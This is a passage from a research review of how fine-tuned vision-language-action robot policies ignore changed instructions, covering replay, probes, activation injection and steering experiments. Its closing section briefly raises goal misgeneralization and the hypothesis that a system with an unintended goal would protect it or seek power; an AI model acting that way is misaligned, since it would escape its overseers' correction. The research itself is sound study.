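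Hou and Zhao's retraining experiments suggest that π0.5 learns a new movement much faster than it learns to choose movements by instruction. Training on 56 demonstrations of one new task raised its success rate on that task from 3.75% to 90%, but a policy trained on a single task doesn't need its instruction. When they trained π0.5 on five new tasks and one original task, it succeeded in 28% of trials on the new tasks. That rate fell to 4% when they mixed the five with all 40 original tasks.

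### Objects in new places

The tests described so far either leave the objects in place or remove them. Zhou and colleagues built LIBERO-PRO to change other parts of a scene as well, including the objects' positions. Most of its tests keep the same instruction, so the trained task is still the correct one. A policy with a standing goal of completing that task should adapt to the changes, as long as it has the skill.

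Zhou and colleagues' best-known observations involve the instruction to put a bottle of salad dressing in the basket. When they replaced the dressing with alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the dressing, the robot reached to where it had been and grasped at the air. When they replaced the instruction with a string such as "xxx", the robot still fetched the dressing. They call these experiments qualitative and illustrate them with single cases, so the experiments show that such failures happen but not how often.

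The success rates of OpenVLA and π0 dropped to zero when the object was moved more than 0.2 units from its training position, and that of π0.5 dropped to zero beyond about 0.4. If a unit is a meter, as is usual in such simulators, 0.2 is four times the width of the widest regions in which LIBERO normally places objects. In that case, the policies failed at positions far outside those they encountered in training, so the failures are less surprising than the phrase "small displacement" makes them sound. On LIBERO-Goal with changed positions, π0.5 succeeded in 38% of trials, while OpenVLA and π0 never did.

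A replayed movement and a failed attempt to reach the object in its new place would both produce a success rate of zero. The direction of the arm's movement suggests replay. Zhou and colleagues report that even when the object was moved only slightly, the gripper went toward the old location instead of the object. Together with the grasps at empty air, this favors replay toward fixed coordinates over both an object-directed habit and a standing goal. The soup is weaker evidence, because an object-directed habit could also lead the arm to the closest substitute. This part of the evidence is also qualitative. Zhou and colleagues' diagnosis of rote memorization fits OpenVLA and π0 better than π0.5.

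By contrast, Fang and colleagues' real-robot trials suggest that π0.5 wasn't replaying movements toward fixed coordinates. One scene had three identical white cups on a table, and the training data mostly showed the arm picking up the middle one. When told to pick up the left cup, π0.5 reached for the middle one in eight of ten trials and lifted it in all eight. When told to pick up the right cup, it lifted the middle one seven times. Fang and colleagues changed the objects' positions at random between trials. If the cups moved by more than the gripper's margin of error, replay toward fixed coordinates can't explain the fifteen successful lifts, but a habit of reaching for the middle cup wherever it is or a standing goal of lifting it can.

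### Swapping the word and swapping the fruit

Comparing these studies is risky because each used different policies and scenes. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) changed the instruction and the position separately for the same policy. They used π0.5 fine-tuned on VLABench, a simulated benchmark with ten kinds of task and 500 demonstrations of each. The task they tested requires the robot to put a named fruit on a plate.

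The first test changed only the fruit's name in the instruction, for example from "pear" to "peach". The arm reached for the original fruit in all ten trials. The second test kept the original name but swapped the fruit with another object in the scene. The robot grasped the named fruit in its new place in only 3 of 18 trials and reportedly went to the original location in the rest.

Together, the two tests favor replay toward the place where the pear had stood. The first test alone would also fit a standing goal of putting the pear on the plate. The second makes that goal unlikely, because a policy pursuing it should have followed the pear, particularly since the instruction still specified the pear. A policy with a habit of reaching for the pear should have followed it too. Bhardwaj and colleagues likewise conclude that the policy relies on a memorized layout.

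They add that their score advances only when the robot grasps the named fruit, so a reach for the wrong object and a fumbled grasp at the right one count the same. The 3 successes in 18 trials are therefore a lower bound on how often the policy went for the right fruit. Suppose that replay predicts the old place with a probability of 0.9 and a habit predicts the fruit's new place with the same probability. The evidence would then be even if the arm had gone to each place nine times, so it favors replay unless at least six of the fifteen failures were fumbled grasps at the right fruit. With only 18 trials on one task, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is also wide, from about 6% to 39%.

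### Fixation on an object and fixation on a location

*Breaking Lock-In* (Huang, Shao and colleagues, 2026) defines lock-in as a policy's failure to respond to new instructions after fine-tuning on few demonstrations. In concept lock-in, the policy keeps applying its skill to the kind of object it was trained on, such as bread, when the instruction names an apple. In spatial lock-in, it keeps going to the trained location, for example to the cup on the right when the instruction specifies the one on the left.

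The distinction between concept lock-in and spatial lock-in helps tell the four hypotheses apart. In Huang and colleagues' example of concept lock-in, the demonstrations show the robot picking up bread from among several foods in random places. A policy that still fetches the bread when told to fetch an apple must be locating it by sight rather than replaying a movement toward fixed coordinates. It could have an object-directed habit or a standing wrong goal. Spatial lock-in could be replay, but the policy could also be using the camera images to find whichever cup is farther to the right.

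Huang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 80 to 100 demonstrations per task. During training, their method uses a penalty to keep the image-processing part of the network close to its original weights. At test time, it amplifies the difference between the network's response to the new instruction and its response to the trained one. This test-time step works like Fang and colleagues' guidance, except that it compares the new instruction with the trained one instead of with no instruction, and applies the correction at every refinement step of the action expert. Huang and colleagues compared their method with RETAIN, an earlier method that blends the network's weights from before and after fine-tuning. The table gives successes in 20 trials with new instructions.

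| Version | Another mug, reversed block stacking, another food | Upper microwave, right plate, left cup |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 19, 19, 17 | 11, 13, 14 |
| Without guidance | 17, 18, 15 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Without the penalty | 9, 7, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| RETAIN | 0, 6, 3 | 0, 0, 2 |

Protecting the image-processing weights restored most of the instruction following for new objects, but it did not help with new locations until the researchers added guidance. The two kinds of lock-in therefore seem to have at least partly different causes. Guidance raised the number of successes on new locations from 0 to between 11 and 14, which is evidence that something had been overriding the instruction. But guidance did not help on those tasks when ordinary fine-tuning had changed the image-processing weights. Such a policy may have lost the ability to follow the instruction.

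The location tasks also have only two candidates each, so avoiding the trained cup can't be distinguished from reaching for the named one. In Fang and colleagues' scene with three cups, their guidance raised reaches for the left cup only from two in ten to three, and for the right cup from three to four. Huang and colleagues' larger gains may be partly due to the lack of a third option.

The RETAIN policy comes closest to the robot counterpart of CoinRun described earlier. In the food task, it put the bread on the plate in 14 of 20 trials even when the food stood in an area that the demonstrations had not covered. When the instruction named another food, it succeeded in only 3 of 20. That is roughly what we would expect of a policy that kept the skill of finding bread and used it for the wrong purpose, but confirming this would require knowing how many of the 17 failures ended with bread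 on the plate. If most did, the result would fit Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization well, though it still wouldn't show whether the policy was pursuing a goal or repeating a habit.

### Scoring the grasp and the choice separately

Emukpere and colleagues designed a simpler task to separate motor skill from instruction following. Five objects, including an apple, a mug and a Rubik's cube, lie on a table, and the instruction names one to grasp. The movement is the same for every instruction, so only the choice of target depends on the words. Over 100 trials, they record how often the arm ends with the named object in its gripper, how often it grasps any object, and how often it finishes within 5 centimeters of the named object. The table shows their results for SmolVLA, which they trained separately for each amount of variation.

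| Where the objects can stand | Grasps the named object | Grasps anything | Ends near the named object |
|---|---|---|---|
| In regions of 4 × 6 cm | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| In regions of 8 × 12 cm | 37% | 48% | 93% |
| In regions of 12 × 16 cm | 41% | 50% | 100% |
| Anywhere on the table | 2% | 12% | 4% |
| Small regions, familiar pairings of object and region | 44% | 57% | 100% |
| Small regions, new pairings | 0% | 31% | 2% |

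The last two rows come from the most informative experiment, in which each object appeared in three of the five regions during training and in the other two during the test, so only the pairings of object and region were new. On familiar pairings, the arm always ended near the named object. Since that object could be in any of three regions, the policy must have used both the name and the image to choose between them. On new pairings, the arm ended near the object in only 2% of trials, compared with about 20% for an arm that chose among the five regions at random. A rate so far below chance suggests that the name led the policy to move the arm to regions where that object had appeared in training.

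The policy seems to have learned a movement for each familiar combination of name and region, without a general ability to find an apple. This replay is more flexible than repeating a single stored path. It also resembles the instruction shortcut that Zhang and colleagues describe, because the words affect where the arm goes but direct it to a place instead of an object. Neither an object-directed habit nor a standing goal of grasping the apple explains why the arm could find it in three regions and almost never in the other two.

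Emukpere and colleagues conclude more broadly that the policies keep their grasping skill but lose the ability to select the right object. Their results only partly support this. When they doubled the width and length of the regions, the arm still ended near the named object in 93% of trials but grasped nothing in 52%, and most of the lost success in that test came from poor grasping. When they placed a single object anywhere on the table, leaving nothing to choose between, SmolVLA grasped it in only 15% of trials. That is better than the 2% with two objects, but still far from reliable grasping.

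π0.5 grasped the named object in 10% of trials with the largest regions and 6% with fully random placement, the only two settings in which it was tested. Only its action expert was trained for these tests, so the low scores reflect that limited training more than what π0.5 can do.

### Newer policies

Ai and colleagues tested whether π0.7 would follow instructions that contradicted patterns in its training data. In the data for clearing tables, the robot always put trash in a trash bin and dishes in a separate bin, so they told it to put the dishes in the trash bin and the trash in the dish bin. The data also showed the robot moving food from a fridge to a microwave, and they asked for the reverse, for which they had collected no demonstrations. π0.5 and π0.6 struggled with both tasks. π0.7 did much better, but for the microwave task it also needed an image of how the scene should look after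 the next step, which a separate network generated from the instruction.

π0.7's success at reversing the bins counts against both replay and a standing wrong goal for that policy, since neither would change with the instruction. The microwave result suggests an instruction that the policy couldn't fully use in the form of words. It had the motor skill, because it could do the task when it received the same request as a picture. But the picture also does some of the work of understanding the request, so this is weaker evidence of latent ability than a result from the policy's own response to the text.

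Ai and colleagues report that the older models π0.5 and π0.6 also succeeded on simple requests, such as picking up a spoon or putting it to the left of a fork. π0.5's failures on LIBERO-CF therefore depend heavily on narrow fine-tuning and are not a fixed property of the model. π0.7 ran without any task-specific fine-tuning in these tests, and its training data were far more diverse than LIBERO's. It is unclear whether it would stay as responsive to instructions after fine-tuning on ten scenes with one task each. This matters in practice because Physical Intelligence began offering its latest models in October 2026 through a beta service that lets customers fine-tune them on their own data.

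Recent policies that follow an instruction at the start can still fail to respond when it changes partway through. Yardımcı (2026), in *Heed*, tested GR00T N1.7, a VLA from NVIDIA, after fine-tuning on LIBERO-Goal, where all ten tasks share one scene. With a fixed instruction, the model succeeded in about 82% of trials, so it was using the text. Yardımcı then let it begin one task and switched the instruction to that of another. The table gives the outcomes of 360 trials for each switching time, measured as a fraction of the first task's usual duration.

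| Time of the switch | Completes only the new task | Completes only the old task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 123 | 57 |
| 0.25 | 15 | 143 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 181 |
| 0.55 | 15 | 199 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 261 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 322 |

The argument from the training loss predicts this, because a policy needs the instruction only until the image shows which task is underway.

When GR00T N1.7 continues the old task after the switch, a habit that the arm's own position keeps triggering is a better explanation than a goal kept from the first instruction or set by the scene alone. The policy computes each action chunk from its current inputs, which no longer include the old instruction. Once the current chunk ends, the old task can continue only because of the current images and joint positions, which rules out a goal kept from the first instruction. The scene alone can't have set a standing goal either, because the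 same scene is used for ten different tasks.

In Yardımcı's main comparison, which switched the instruction at 0.4 and 0.7, GR00T N1.7 completed the new task in 96 of 2,160 trials and π0.5 in 18. When the instruction stayed fixed, π0.5 completed 89% of its trials. After a switch, it completed only the old task in 29% and neither task in 70%. If it had ignored the new instruction, it should have finished the old task nearly as often as usual. The switch seems to have disrupted its behavior, which makes most of these trials capability failures rather than competent pursuit of the wrong goal.

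Other tests have found a less severe problem. Yardımcı cites DeRail, a study of instruction switches, in which π0.5's success on its LIBERO-Goal-Switch benchmark fell from 90.0% to 34.4% as the switch came later. Yardımcı also describes an experiment called Wormhole, in which a scripted controller moved the arm from the old task toward the new one before returning control to the policy. After training on recordings of this, π0.5 followed between 85% and 92% of late switches, up from about 1%. The policy had apparently lacked the ability to turn back, which people never needed to show in demonstrations with a single instruction.

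## What the networks represent and what controls their actions

Behavioral tests have trouble detecting an overridden instruction, because a policy may represent the instruction internally without its movements showing it. Researchers can also look inside the network, usually with a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a piece of information in the network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it to choose movements. For example, shadows in a robot's camera images might let a probe recover the time of day even if the arm moves the same way at noon and at dusk.

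Bhardwaj and colleagues distinguish three claims that researchers often confuse. Information is weakly decodable if a probe reads it correctly in situations like those it was trained on. It is strongly decodable if the same probe stays correct when researchers change the inputs that ought to change the answer. It is steerable if shifting the network's activity along the probe's direction makes the network act as though the information had changed. Only steerability shows that the information affects what the robot does.

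They applied these definitions to task progress, the fraction of a demonstration's duration that remains. A system that steers toward an outcome might track how far away the outcome is. They used the π0.5 policy that mostly reached for a fruit's old place after they moved the fruit. A probe on the first layer of its language model accounted for 95% of the variation in progress, but its readings hardly changed when the instruction named a different fruit, so it was relying on the images. They then trained a new probe on a later layer, adding examples with swapped instructions, which they labeled as zero progress. This probe responded to the instruction but accounted for only 33% of the variation in progress on ordinary examples. It may have learned only to detect a mismatch between the fruit named and the fruit the arm was approaching. Either way, the network's activity must differ between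 the two instructions, even though the arm fetches the same fruit.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested steerability by shifting the first layer's activity by an amount that should have corresponded to skipping ahead by a fifth of the task. The policy's commands did not become more like those from later in the demonstration, and probes on later layers did not detect the shift. They conclude that progress is readable but not steerable. However, they tested only one direction, one layer and one size of shift, so the network may still use progress in some other form.

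### The requested object is readable but rarely fetched

Jiang and colleagues studied the same gap for the object that the instruction names. They tested two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which are also trained to predict how the scene will change. In each of the ten LIBERO-Object scenes, they asked for each of the five groceries other than the usual one. They ran a similar test with the two VLAs on a real robot in six scenes. The table shows how often the arm made a committed move toward each object and how often it completed the task with that object.

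| Policy and setting | Heads for the original object | Completes the original task | Heads for the requested object | Completes the requested task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO-Object | 86.5% | 69.5% | 13.0% | 11.5% |
| π0.5, real robot | 80.8% | 74.2% | 10.8% | 5.8% |
| GR00T N1.7, LIBERO-Object | 96.5% | 90.9% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, real robot | 94.2% | 90.8% | 4.2% | 3.3% |
| FastWAM, LIBERO-Object | 98.3% | 95.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
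| LingBot-VA, LIBERO-Object | 96.3% | 84.4% | 1.8% | 1.3% |

Learning to predict future images evidently did not make the world-action models follow instructions. For π0.5 on LIBERO-Object, the gap between the two columns for the original object shows that the arm headed for that object but failed to deliver it in about one trial in six. π0.5 succeeded 98.2% of the time with the original instruction, and still succeeded 96.6% of the time when Jiang and colleagues replaced the nouns with random ones such as "volcano". Naming another object on the table therefore disturbed π0.5's movement more than naming something absent, even when it did not redirect the arm.

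Whole sentences of nonsense had a larger effect, reducing π0.5's success to 64.9% on LIBERO-Object and to 11.7% on LIBERO-Goal, where only the instruction identifies the task. Jiang and colleagues also applied each network's final output step to the activity of its earlier layers, which shows roughly what command the network would give if it stopped computing there. With the images held fixed, names of absent objects changed these provisional commands least, names of visible objects changed them more, and random sentences changed them most. The analysis used a single successful run per model and measured how much the commands changed, not whether they shifted toward the named object.

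They then trained probes on π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, using ten scenes with six possible targets each, for 60 combinations. For each combination, they averaged the network's activity over the positions of the instruction's words. They used these averages to train one probe to identify the requested object and another to identify the scene. Both probes were almost perfect on combinations held out from training, before and after fine-tuning.

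This result rules out the explanation that the network loses the object's name altogether. It is weaker evidence that the network understands the request. The activity at the positions of the words "barbecue sauce" starts out as a code for those words, so a probe could recover the name even if the network never connects it to the bottle on the table. The network needs to connect the name with a place in the image to fetch the bottle, and these probes do not test for that. In one example from Jiang and colleagues, the connection seems to be wrong. The instruction names the barbecue sauce, but the attention from the name (the weights that set how much the network draws on each part of the image) still falls on the tomato sauce.

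### How fine-tuning reorganizes the instruction

Jiang and colleagues also compared π0.5's activity before and after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, instructions that named the same object produced similar activity even when the scenes differed. Afterward, the first layer still grouped instructions by object, but the middle layers grouped them mostly by scene. Activity in the last layers was more scattered, with some grouping by object.

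To measure the change, they broke the activity down into 12 components shared by the two versions of the network and calculated how much of each component's variation depends on the scene or the object alone:

U_scene = R²_ST − R²_T

U_target = R²_ST − R²_S

R²_S is the share of the variation that the scene explains, R²_T is the share that the requested object explains, and R²_ST is the share that both explain together. If the object alone explains 30% and both together explain 90%, then U_scene is the difference, 60%. In every analyzed layer from the second onward, all 12 components moved toward a higher U_scene and a lower U_target.

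We would expect a policy that follows instructions to depend somewhat on the scene, because the barbecue sauce is in different places in different scenes. But the formula counts only the part of the scene's effect that is the same for all six objects, and that part doesn't help the policy find a particular object. The shift therefore fits a network that increasingly encodes which familiar scene it is in.

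Jiang and colleagues also use attention to estimate how much the instruction contributes to the action expert's activity. For π0.5 on LIBERO, the share is between 25.6% and 27.9%, which they call relatively weak. But an instruction takes up far fewer input positions than the images, so a quarter of the total is not obviously small. If the range includes LIBERO-Goal, where π0.5 depends heavily on its instruction, the share also can't explain why the instruction controls the arm there but not in LIBERO-Object.

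None of these internal analyses altered the network's activity, and Jiang and colleagues state that the analyses do not establish a causal mechanism. The shift toward the scene might cause the failure to follow instructions, or fine-tuning on scenes with one task each might produce the shift and the failure independently.

### Where changes in wording affect the actions

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, intervened on the activity of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They ran each network twice on the same images, once with the original instruction and once with an altered one. They then copied the activity of one action-expert layer from the original run into the altered run and measured how this changed the output's distance from the demonstrated action. A large change means the layer carries information that the new wording affected.

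The experiment used 10,000 moments from the LIBERO-Long demonstrations and five kinds of alteration to the instruction. Deleting the instruction or reversing a direction in it, such as changing "the left plate" to "the right plate", strongly affected both models. Using synonyms, using more general words, or naming an object absent from the scene had little effect. The result for absent objects agrees with Jiang and colleagues' results for absent nouns. In GR00T N1.7 the effects were concentrated in the early layers, while in π0.5 they were spread over the earliest layers and some later ones.

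For most layers, Wulff and Cangelosi estimated the effect of copying with a faster approximation. On the layers where they also did the copying, the estimated and measured effects correlated closely for GR00T N1.7 (0.95) but hardly at all for π0.5 (0.09). For reversed directions in π0.5, the two effects had opposite signs. Their map of where language has an effect is therefore much more reliable for GR00T N1.7.

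Both models' actions thus depend causally on the instruction, but the results can't show whether the models use it correctly. The experiment compared every output with the original demonstration, so the score would get worse whether "the right plate" correctly sent the arm to the other plate or only made the movement clumsy. Wulff and Cangelosi say that testing for correct use would require letting the robot act on the altered instructions.

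### Copying one task's activity into another

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, let the robot act while they replaced much larger parts of the network's activity. They call the method activation injection. For π0.5, it works as follows:

1. The policy carries out task A in scene A, and a computer records the action expert's activity at every step.
2. The policy starts task B in scene B, with the instruction for task B.
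3. At each step, the researchers overwrite the activity in the last two of the action expert's 18 layers with the activity recorded at the same step of task A.
4. The network computes its commands from the overwritten activity, and the robot carries them out.
5. The researchers compare these commands with those from ordinary runs of task A and task B.

Grant and colleagues reason that if the injected activity represents the task as a concept, the policy should adapt task A to what it sees in scene B. If the activity represents a movement toward stored coordinates, the arm should repeat its path from task A. π0.5 followed task A in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated runs and completed task B in 2.6%. They conclude that the action expert holds "coordinate-bound motor programs" and that the scene determines which one runs.

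The 99.6% is an override rate, which is based on the directions of the commands. The cosine of two commands is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. At each step, Grant and colleagues calculate

Δ = cos(injected command, command in A) − cos(injected command, command in B)

A positive Δ means that the injected run behaves more like task A. If Δ is between −0.05 and 0.05, the step is a tie, and the main override rate leaves it out. The table shows how much leaving out ties changes the rate.

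| Policy | Override rate without ties | Override rate over all steps | Share of ties | Completes task B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 77.9% | 20.9% | 5.0% |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 39.5% | 60.0% | 0.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | not given for this measure | not given for this measure | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 52.1% | no tie category | 0.0% |

X-VLA's two rates describe the same runs. About 40% of steps were not ties, and 99.8% of those favored task A, which is about 40% of all steps. Leaving out ties is reasonable if they occur because the two tasks call for the same movement, but it exaggerates the effect if they occur because the injected command resembles neither task.

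For GR00T N1.5, Grant and colleagues also report an override rate of 6.7% with ties included. Ties made up only 5.6% of the total, so they can't account for most of the drop from 57.0%. The lower figure was calculated from 180 of the 270 runs by comparing the gripper's velocity instead of the commands, so it mainly shows how much the result depends on the measure.

SmolVLA's rate combines two experiments. Injecting into its action expert, as in π0.5, gave 78.6%, and injecting into its vision-language model gave 25.6%. Grant and colleagues attribute SmolVLA's resistance to the way its two parts alternate. But the injection was also weaker in this model, because it replaced only what one component of each layer adds to the running activity and left the rest of task B's activity unchanged.

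Comparing the commands' directions is also a lenient test of whether the arm repeats a path. When Grant and colleagues shuffled the order of task A's recorded steps in π0.5, the override rate was still 87.0%, although an arm that makes the right movements in the wrong order is unlikely to reach the object. A stricter test compares the gripper's whole path and allows for differences in speed. By that test, 87.0% of 338 injected runs were closer to task A than to task B, compared with 98.5% by the commands' directions.

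### What the injection can and cannot show

To test whether any disturbance to the network would cause the override, Grant and colleagues injected random activity of the same strength at the same layers. The policy's behavior then resembled task A about half the time, as expected by chance, so the content of the recorded activity matters.

A more serious problem is that the injection overwrites the network's last two layers, after which the camera's view of scene B can no longer affect the commands. Grant and colleagues report that the network's output exactly matches task A's command if they also reuse the random numbers the action expert started from. They did not reuse them in the simulated runs, which made the injected commands less accurate. The arm therefore follows task A's path because the injection supplies task A's commands, and it would do so whether task A's run came from a goal,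 a habit or a replayed movement. Similarly, if someone recorded the nerve signals in a person's arm as that person picked up a cup, then moved the cup and sent the same signals to the arm again, the hand would miss it, even though the person had been reaching for the cup the first time.

Grant and colleagues also ran the experiment on a real UR10e arm. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 335 demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks, including putting a soft toy in a bowl and stacking a gray block on a blue one. When they injected the stacking activity while the instruction asked for the toy, the arm stacked the blocks in 26 of 26 trials. When they injected the toy activity while the instruction asked for stacking, it delivered the toy in 18 of 26 trials and reached for it but failed to grasp it in the other eight. Without injection the arm never did the other task, and with random activity it did so once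 in 48 trials.

They then moved the object 10 to 15 centimeters from its recorded position. In all 50 trials with injection, the arm went to the recorded coordinates, where it closed its gripper on nothing or, if another block was there, picked up that block instead. Without injection, and with the instruction for that task, the policy went to the object's new position.

The trials without injection are better evidence of what the policy does on its own. In those trials, π0.5 used its camera images to find the object, which counts against replay toward fixed coordinates, at least on this arm and with moves of this size. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the fixation on coordinates "belongs to the injected program", but they still present the 50 trials as support for their account of why VLAs fail when objects move. The trials don't support that account, because an ordinary run has no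 recorded activity directing the arm to the object's old position.

Grant and colleagues also found that, in LIBERO-Object, changing the object's name in π0.5's instructions had no detectable effect on where the gripper ended up over 220 trials. Removing the instruction reduced success from 91.0% to 31.6%. They infer that the policy needs an object's name to start the task but doesn't use it to decide where to go. When told not to do the task, the policy did it anyway in 29 of 30 trials. On one LIBERO-Long task, π0.5 failed from all 25 starting layouts in one series but succeeded from 23 and 20 of the 25 in the neighboring series. This contrast between similar layouts suggests that its skill is tied to particular arrangements of objects. These findings fit both replay and an object-directed habit.

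### Selecting a task without an instruction

Grant and colleagues' strongest evidence about goals comes from the vision-language model, which processes the instruction before the action expert produces movements. They ran π0.5 in the LIBERO-Goal scene, which has ten possible tasks, and replaced the instruction with a meaningless string of the same length. They averaged the difference in the network's activity between the real instruction and the meaningless string. Then they added this average difference, as a single direction, to the activity at an early layer while the policy ran with the meaningless string.

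π0.5 completed the chosen task in 12 of 150 trials with the meaningless string alone, 113 with the added direction, and 139 with the real instruction. A random direction of the same size gave 6 successes, and the direction for another task gave 2. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe the choice of task as steerable.

The same approach worked in three of the other four VLAs (SmolVLA, X-VLA and GR00T N1.5), but the edit had to make a separate change at each word position. The tasks for SmolVLA came from LIBERO-Object, and those for the other two came from LIBERO-Goal.

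| Policy | Meaningless string | With the edit | With a random edit | Real instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 12/150 | 113/150 | 6/150 | 139/150 |
| SmolVLA | 0/50 | 26/50 | 0/150 | 46/50 |
| X-VLA | 2/90 | 50/90 | 3/90 | 86/90 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 3/100 | 93/100 | 10/100 | 91/100 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 6/30 | 8/30 | 6/30 | 30/30 |

OpenVLA-OFT, the one policy that did not respond, processes images, words and actions in a single network without a separate action expert.

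The effect of an intervention depends on where in the network researchers make it, as well as on what they change. Near the end of π0.5's action expert, Grant and colleagues found 20 dimensions from which a classifier could tell four tasks apart 72% of the time. They copied the activity in only those dimensions from one task into another. This usually did not change what the robot did, even though the dimensions carried information about the task. In four of the five pairs of tasks they tried, the robot still completed the second task in most or all trials.

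Grant and colleagues computed each successful edit from runs in the same scene, with a task the policy could already do there, and didn't test the edits against a competing instruction. An experiment closer to the barbecue-sauce case would take the direction for "barbecue sauce" from the scene where π0.5 learned to fetch it, and add it in the tomato-sauce scene. If the arm then fetched the barbecue sauce, the network must already have had the ability, and something must have kept the instruction from triggering it.

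### Whether a selector and a movement amount to a goal

Grant and colleagues write that the vision-language model holds the goal and the action expert holds the coordinates. Their edits show that an internal state selects what the robot does, but that state is a goal representation only if it also represents an outcome and the network selects actions because they lead to that outcome.

A network could select movements the way a jukebox selects records. Pressing a button on a jukebox plays whatever record is in a certain slot, so if someone has rearranged the records, the wrong song comes on. The network could have one state for each of the ten LIBERO-Goal instructions and one stored movement for each state. Training on LIBERO-Goal requires no more than this. If the selected movement always goes to the same coordinates, the network is replaying stored movements, and calling the state that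 selects them a goal doesn't help predict what the arm will do.

The case is less clear if the selected movement adapts to the scene. The uninjected policy on the UR10e followed objects to new places, so the selected movement must have been more flexible than a fixed path, but it could still have been a habit directed at objects. Researchers could test this by adding the edit for a task such as putting the wine bottle on the rack, after moving the rack and blocking the usual path. If the arm still got the bottle onto the rack by a new route, the state would be selecting movements for what they achieve, or doing something close to that.

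If the network has a selector, the tomato-sauce scene in the original failure may have put it in the tomato-sauce state regardless of the instruction. The robot would then have correctly carried out the wrong selection. This would resemble a wrong goal more than a single memorized reflex does, because the error would be in the selector, which could have been set differently. Jiang and colleagues found that the scene dominates the network's middle layers, which would fit this account, but they did not test whether changing those layers changes the robot's choice.

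### Memorized and general features

Probes can detect only what researchers decide to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits a policy's activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something recognizable, such as a closing gripper. Researchers can then check how many features are general and how many are specific to particular demonstrations.

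*Beyond Task Success* (2026) sorts features into three types by how many episodes they appear in, how often they switch on, how long they stay on and how strongly they activate.

- **Memorized** features respond to particular episodes or objects, or to short fragments of a movement.
- **Reactive-general** features respond to the current state or phase of a task, such as grasping or lifting, in many different episodes.
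- **Predictive-general** features carry information about future states or actions, also in many different episodes.

A policy that replays stored movements would presumably rely mostly on memorized features, while one that selects movements by their outcomes should need some features that predict the future. But a predictive feature doesn't prove that the policy has a goal, since a network that replays a movement could also contain information about the next part of it.

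Grant and colleagues predict that policies fine-tuned on more diverse data will be less bound to coordinates, and they cite *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, by Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), as feature-level support. In their own experiments they varied only the amount of data. Fine-tuning π0.5 on a tenth of the LIBERO-Goal demonstrations left the override rate at 54 of 54 runs, though an injection this late in the network would probably give the same result for any competent policy. Grant and colleagues also report that Swann and colleagues could change which object a real robot controlled by π0.5 went for by adjusting single features while the instruction was empty. This is evidence of internal states tied to the choice of object, which a policy with only one stored movement per scene would not need.

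But counting features does not show how much each one affects the policy's actions. When Grant and colleagues removed features associated with concepts such as "open" or "bowl" one at a time, about half of the removals had no effect on π0.5's success, and 92% had none on OpenVLA-OFT's. They also replaced π0.5's activity with an autoencoder's reconstruction of it, averaged over the 50 positions in an action chunk. The autoencoder captured more than 95% of the variation in the activity it was trained on, but the policy's success fell from 89.9% to 3.3%, so the policy evidently depended on something in the small part that was missing. Even if memorized features made up most of a policy's activity, general features could still control its actions, and the reverse is also possible.

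### A maze network with a movable target

Researchers have found an internal target in a much simpler network. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent by reinforcement learning to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the upper right corner. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for the part of the network that made the agent move toward the cheese.

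The network processes the maze as a stack of grids, called channels, which each keep the layout of the image. Mini and colleagues identified 11 channels in a middle layer that tracked where the cheese was. They then edited these channels by hand so that activity was high at a place without cheese, and the agent often went there. In some cases, changing a single number was enough. Their control was only partial, and they describe the network as having several goals that depend on the context.

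This experiment changed the maze agent's target and left the network to find the way, whereas Grant and colleagues' injection into the action expert copied the finished commands. The altered activity can't have been a stored sequence of moves, because the agent found its way through the corridors to a target the researchers had chosen. The activity represented a place, and the network used it to select moves that led there. What happened on arrival may have had no influence on those moves, but the agent's internal state meets much more of the definition of a goal representation than anything the injection experiments found in a VLA.

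A robot version would start by finding the activity in π0.5 that tracks the tomato sauce's position. Researchers would then change that activity to indicate an empty spot on the table and start the arm from several positions. If the arm reached the empty spot each time, the network would be steering toward a place it represents internally. If the arm still went to the sauce's usual position, the activity would be more information that a probe can decode but the policy does not use.

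## What these failures can show about AI alignment

Some conclusions that people might draw from the barbecue-sauce episode don't depend on what happens inside the network, while others fail if the arm was only replaying a movement. Robot failures could be cited for at least four claims about AI systems in general:

- Good test scores do not show that a system follows instructions.
- Ambiguous training data allow a system to settle on a rule that its designers did not intend.
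- A capable system can pursue an unintended goal in new situations.
- A system with such a goal would protect it, or seek power in order to achieve it.

### Test scores and ambiguous data

The claim about test scores needs only an example of a system that does well on a standard test but does something other than what it is told when the instruction changes. Jiang and colleagues showed that π0.5 is such a system by changing which groceries the instructions named in the LIBERO-Object scenes. The example supports the claim equally well whether the policy is replaying movements or pursuing a wrong goal.

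The problem also appears outside LIBERO. On RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, the world-action model FastWAM succeeded in 91.9% of trials with the proper instruction and 51.0% with an unrelated sentence in its place. Someone who sees only the first figure can't tell how many of those successes required the instruction. Jiang and colleagues therefore propose a stricter criterion for progress, which is whether policies reliably follow a valid change in what the user wants, even when the scene favors something else.

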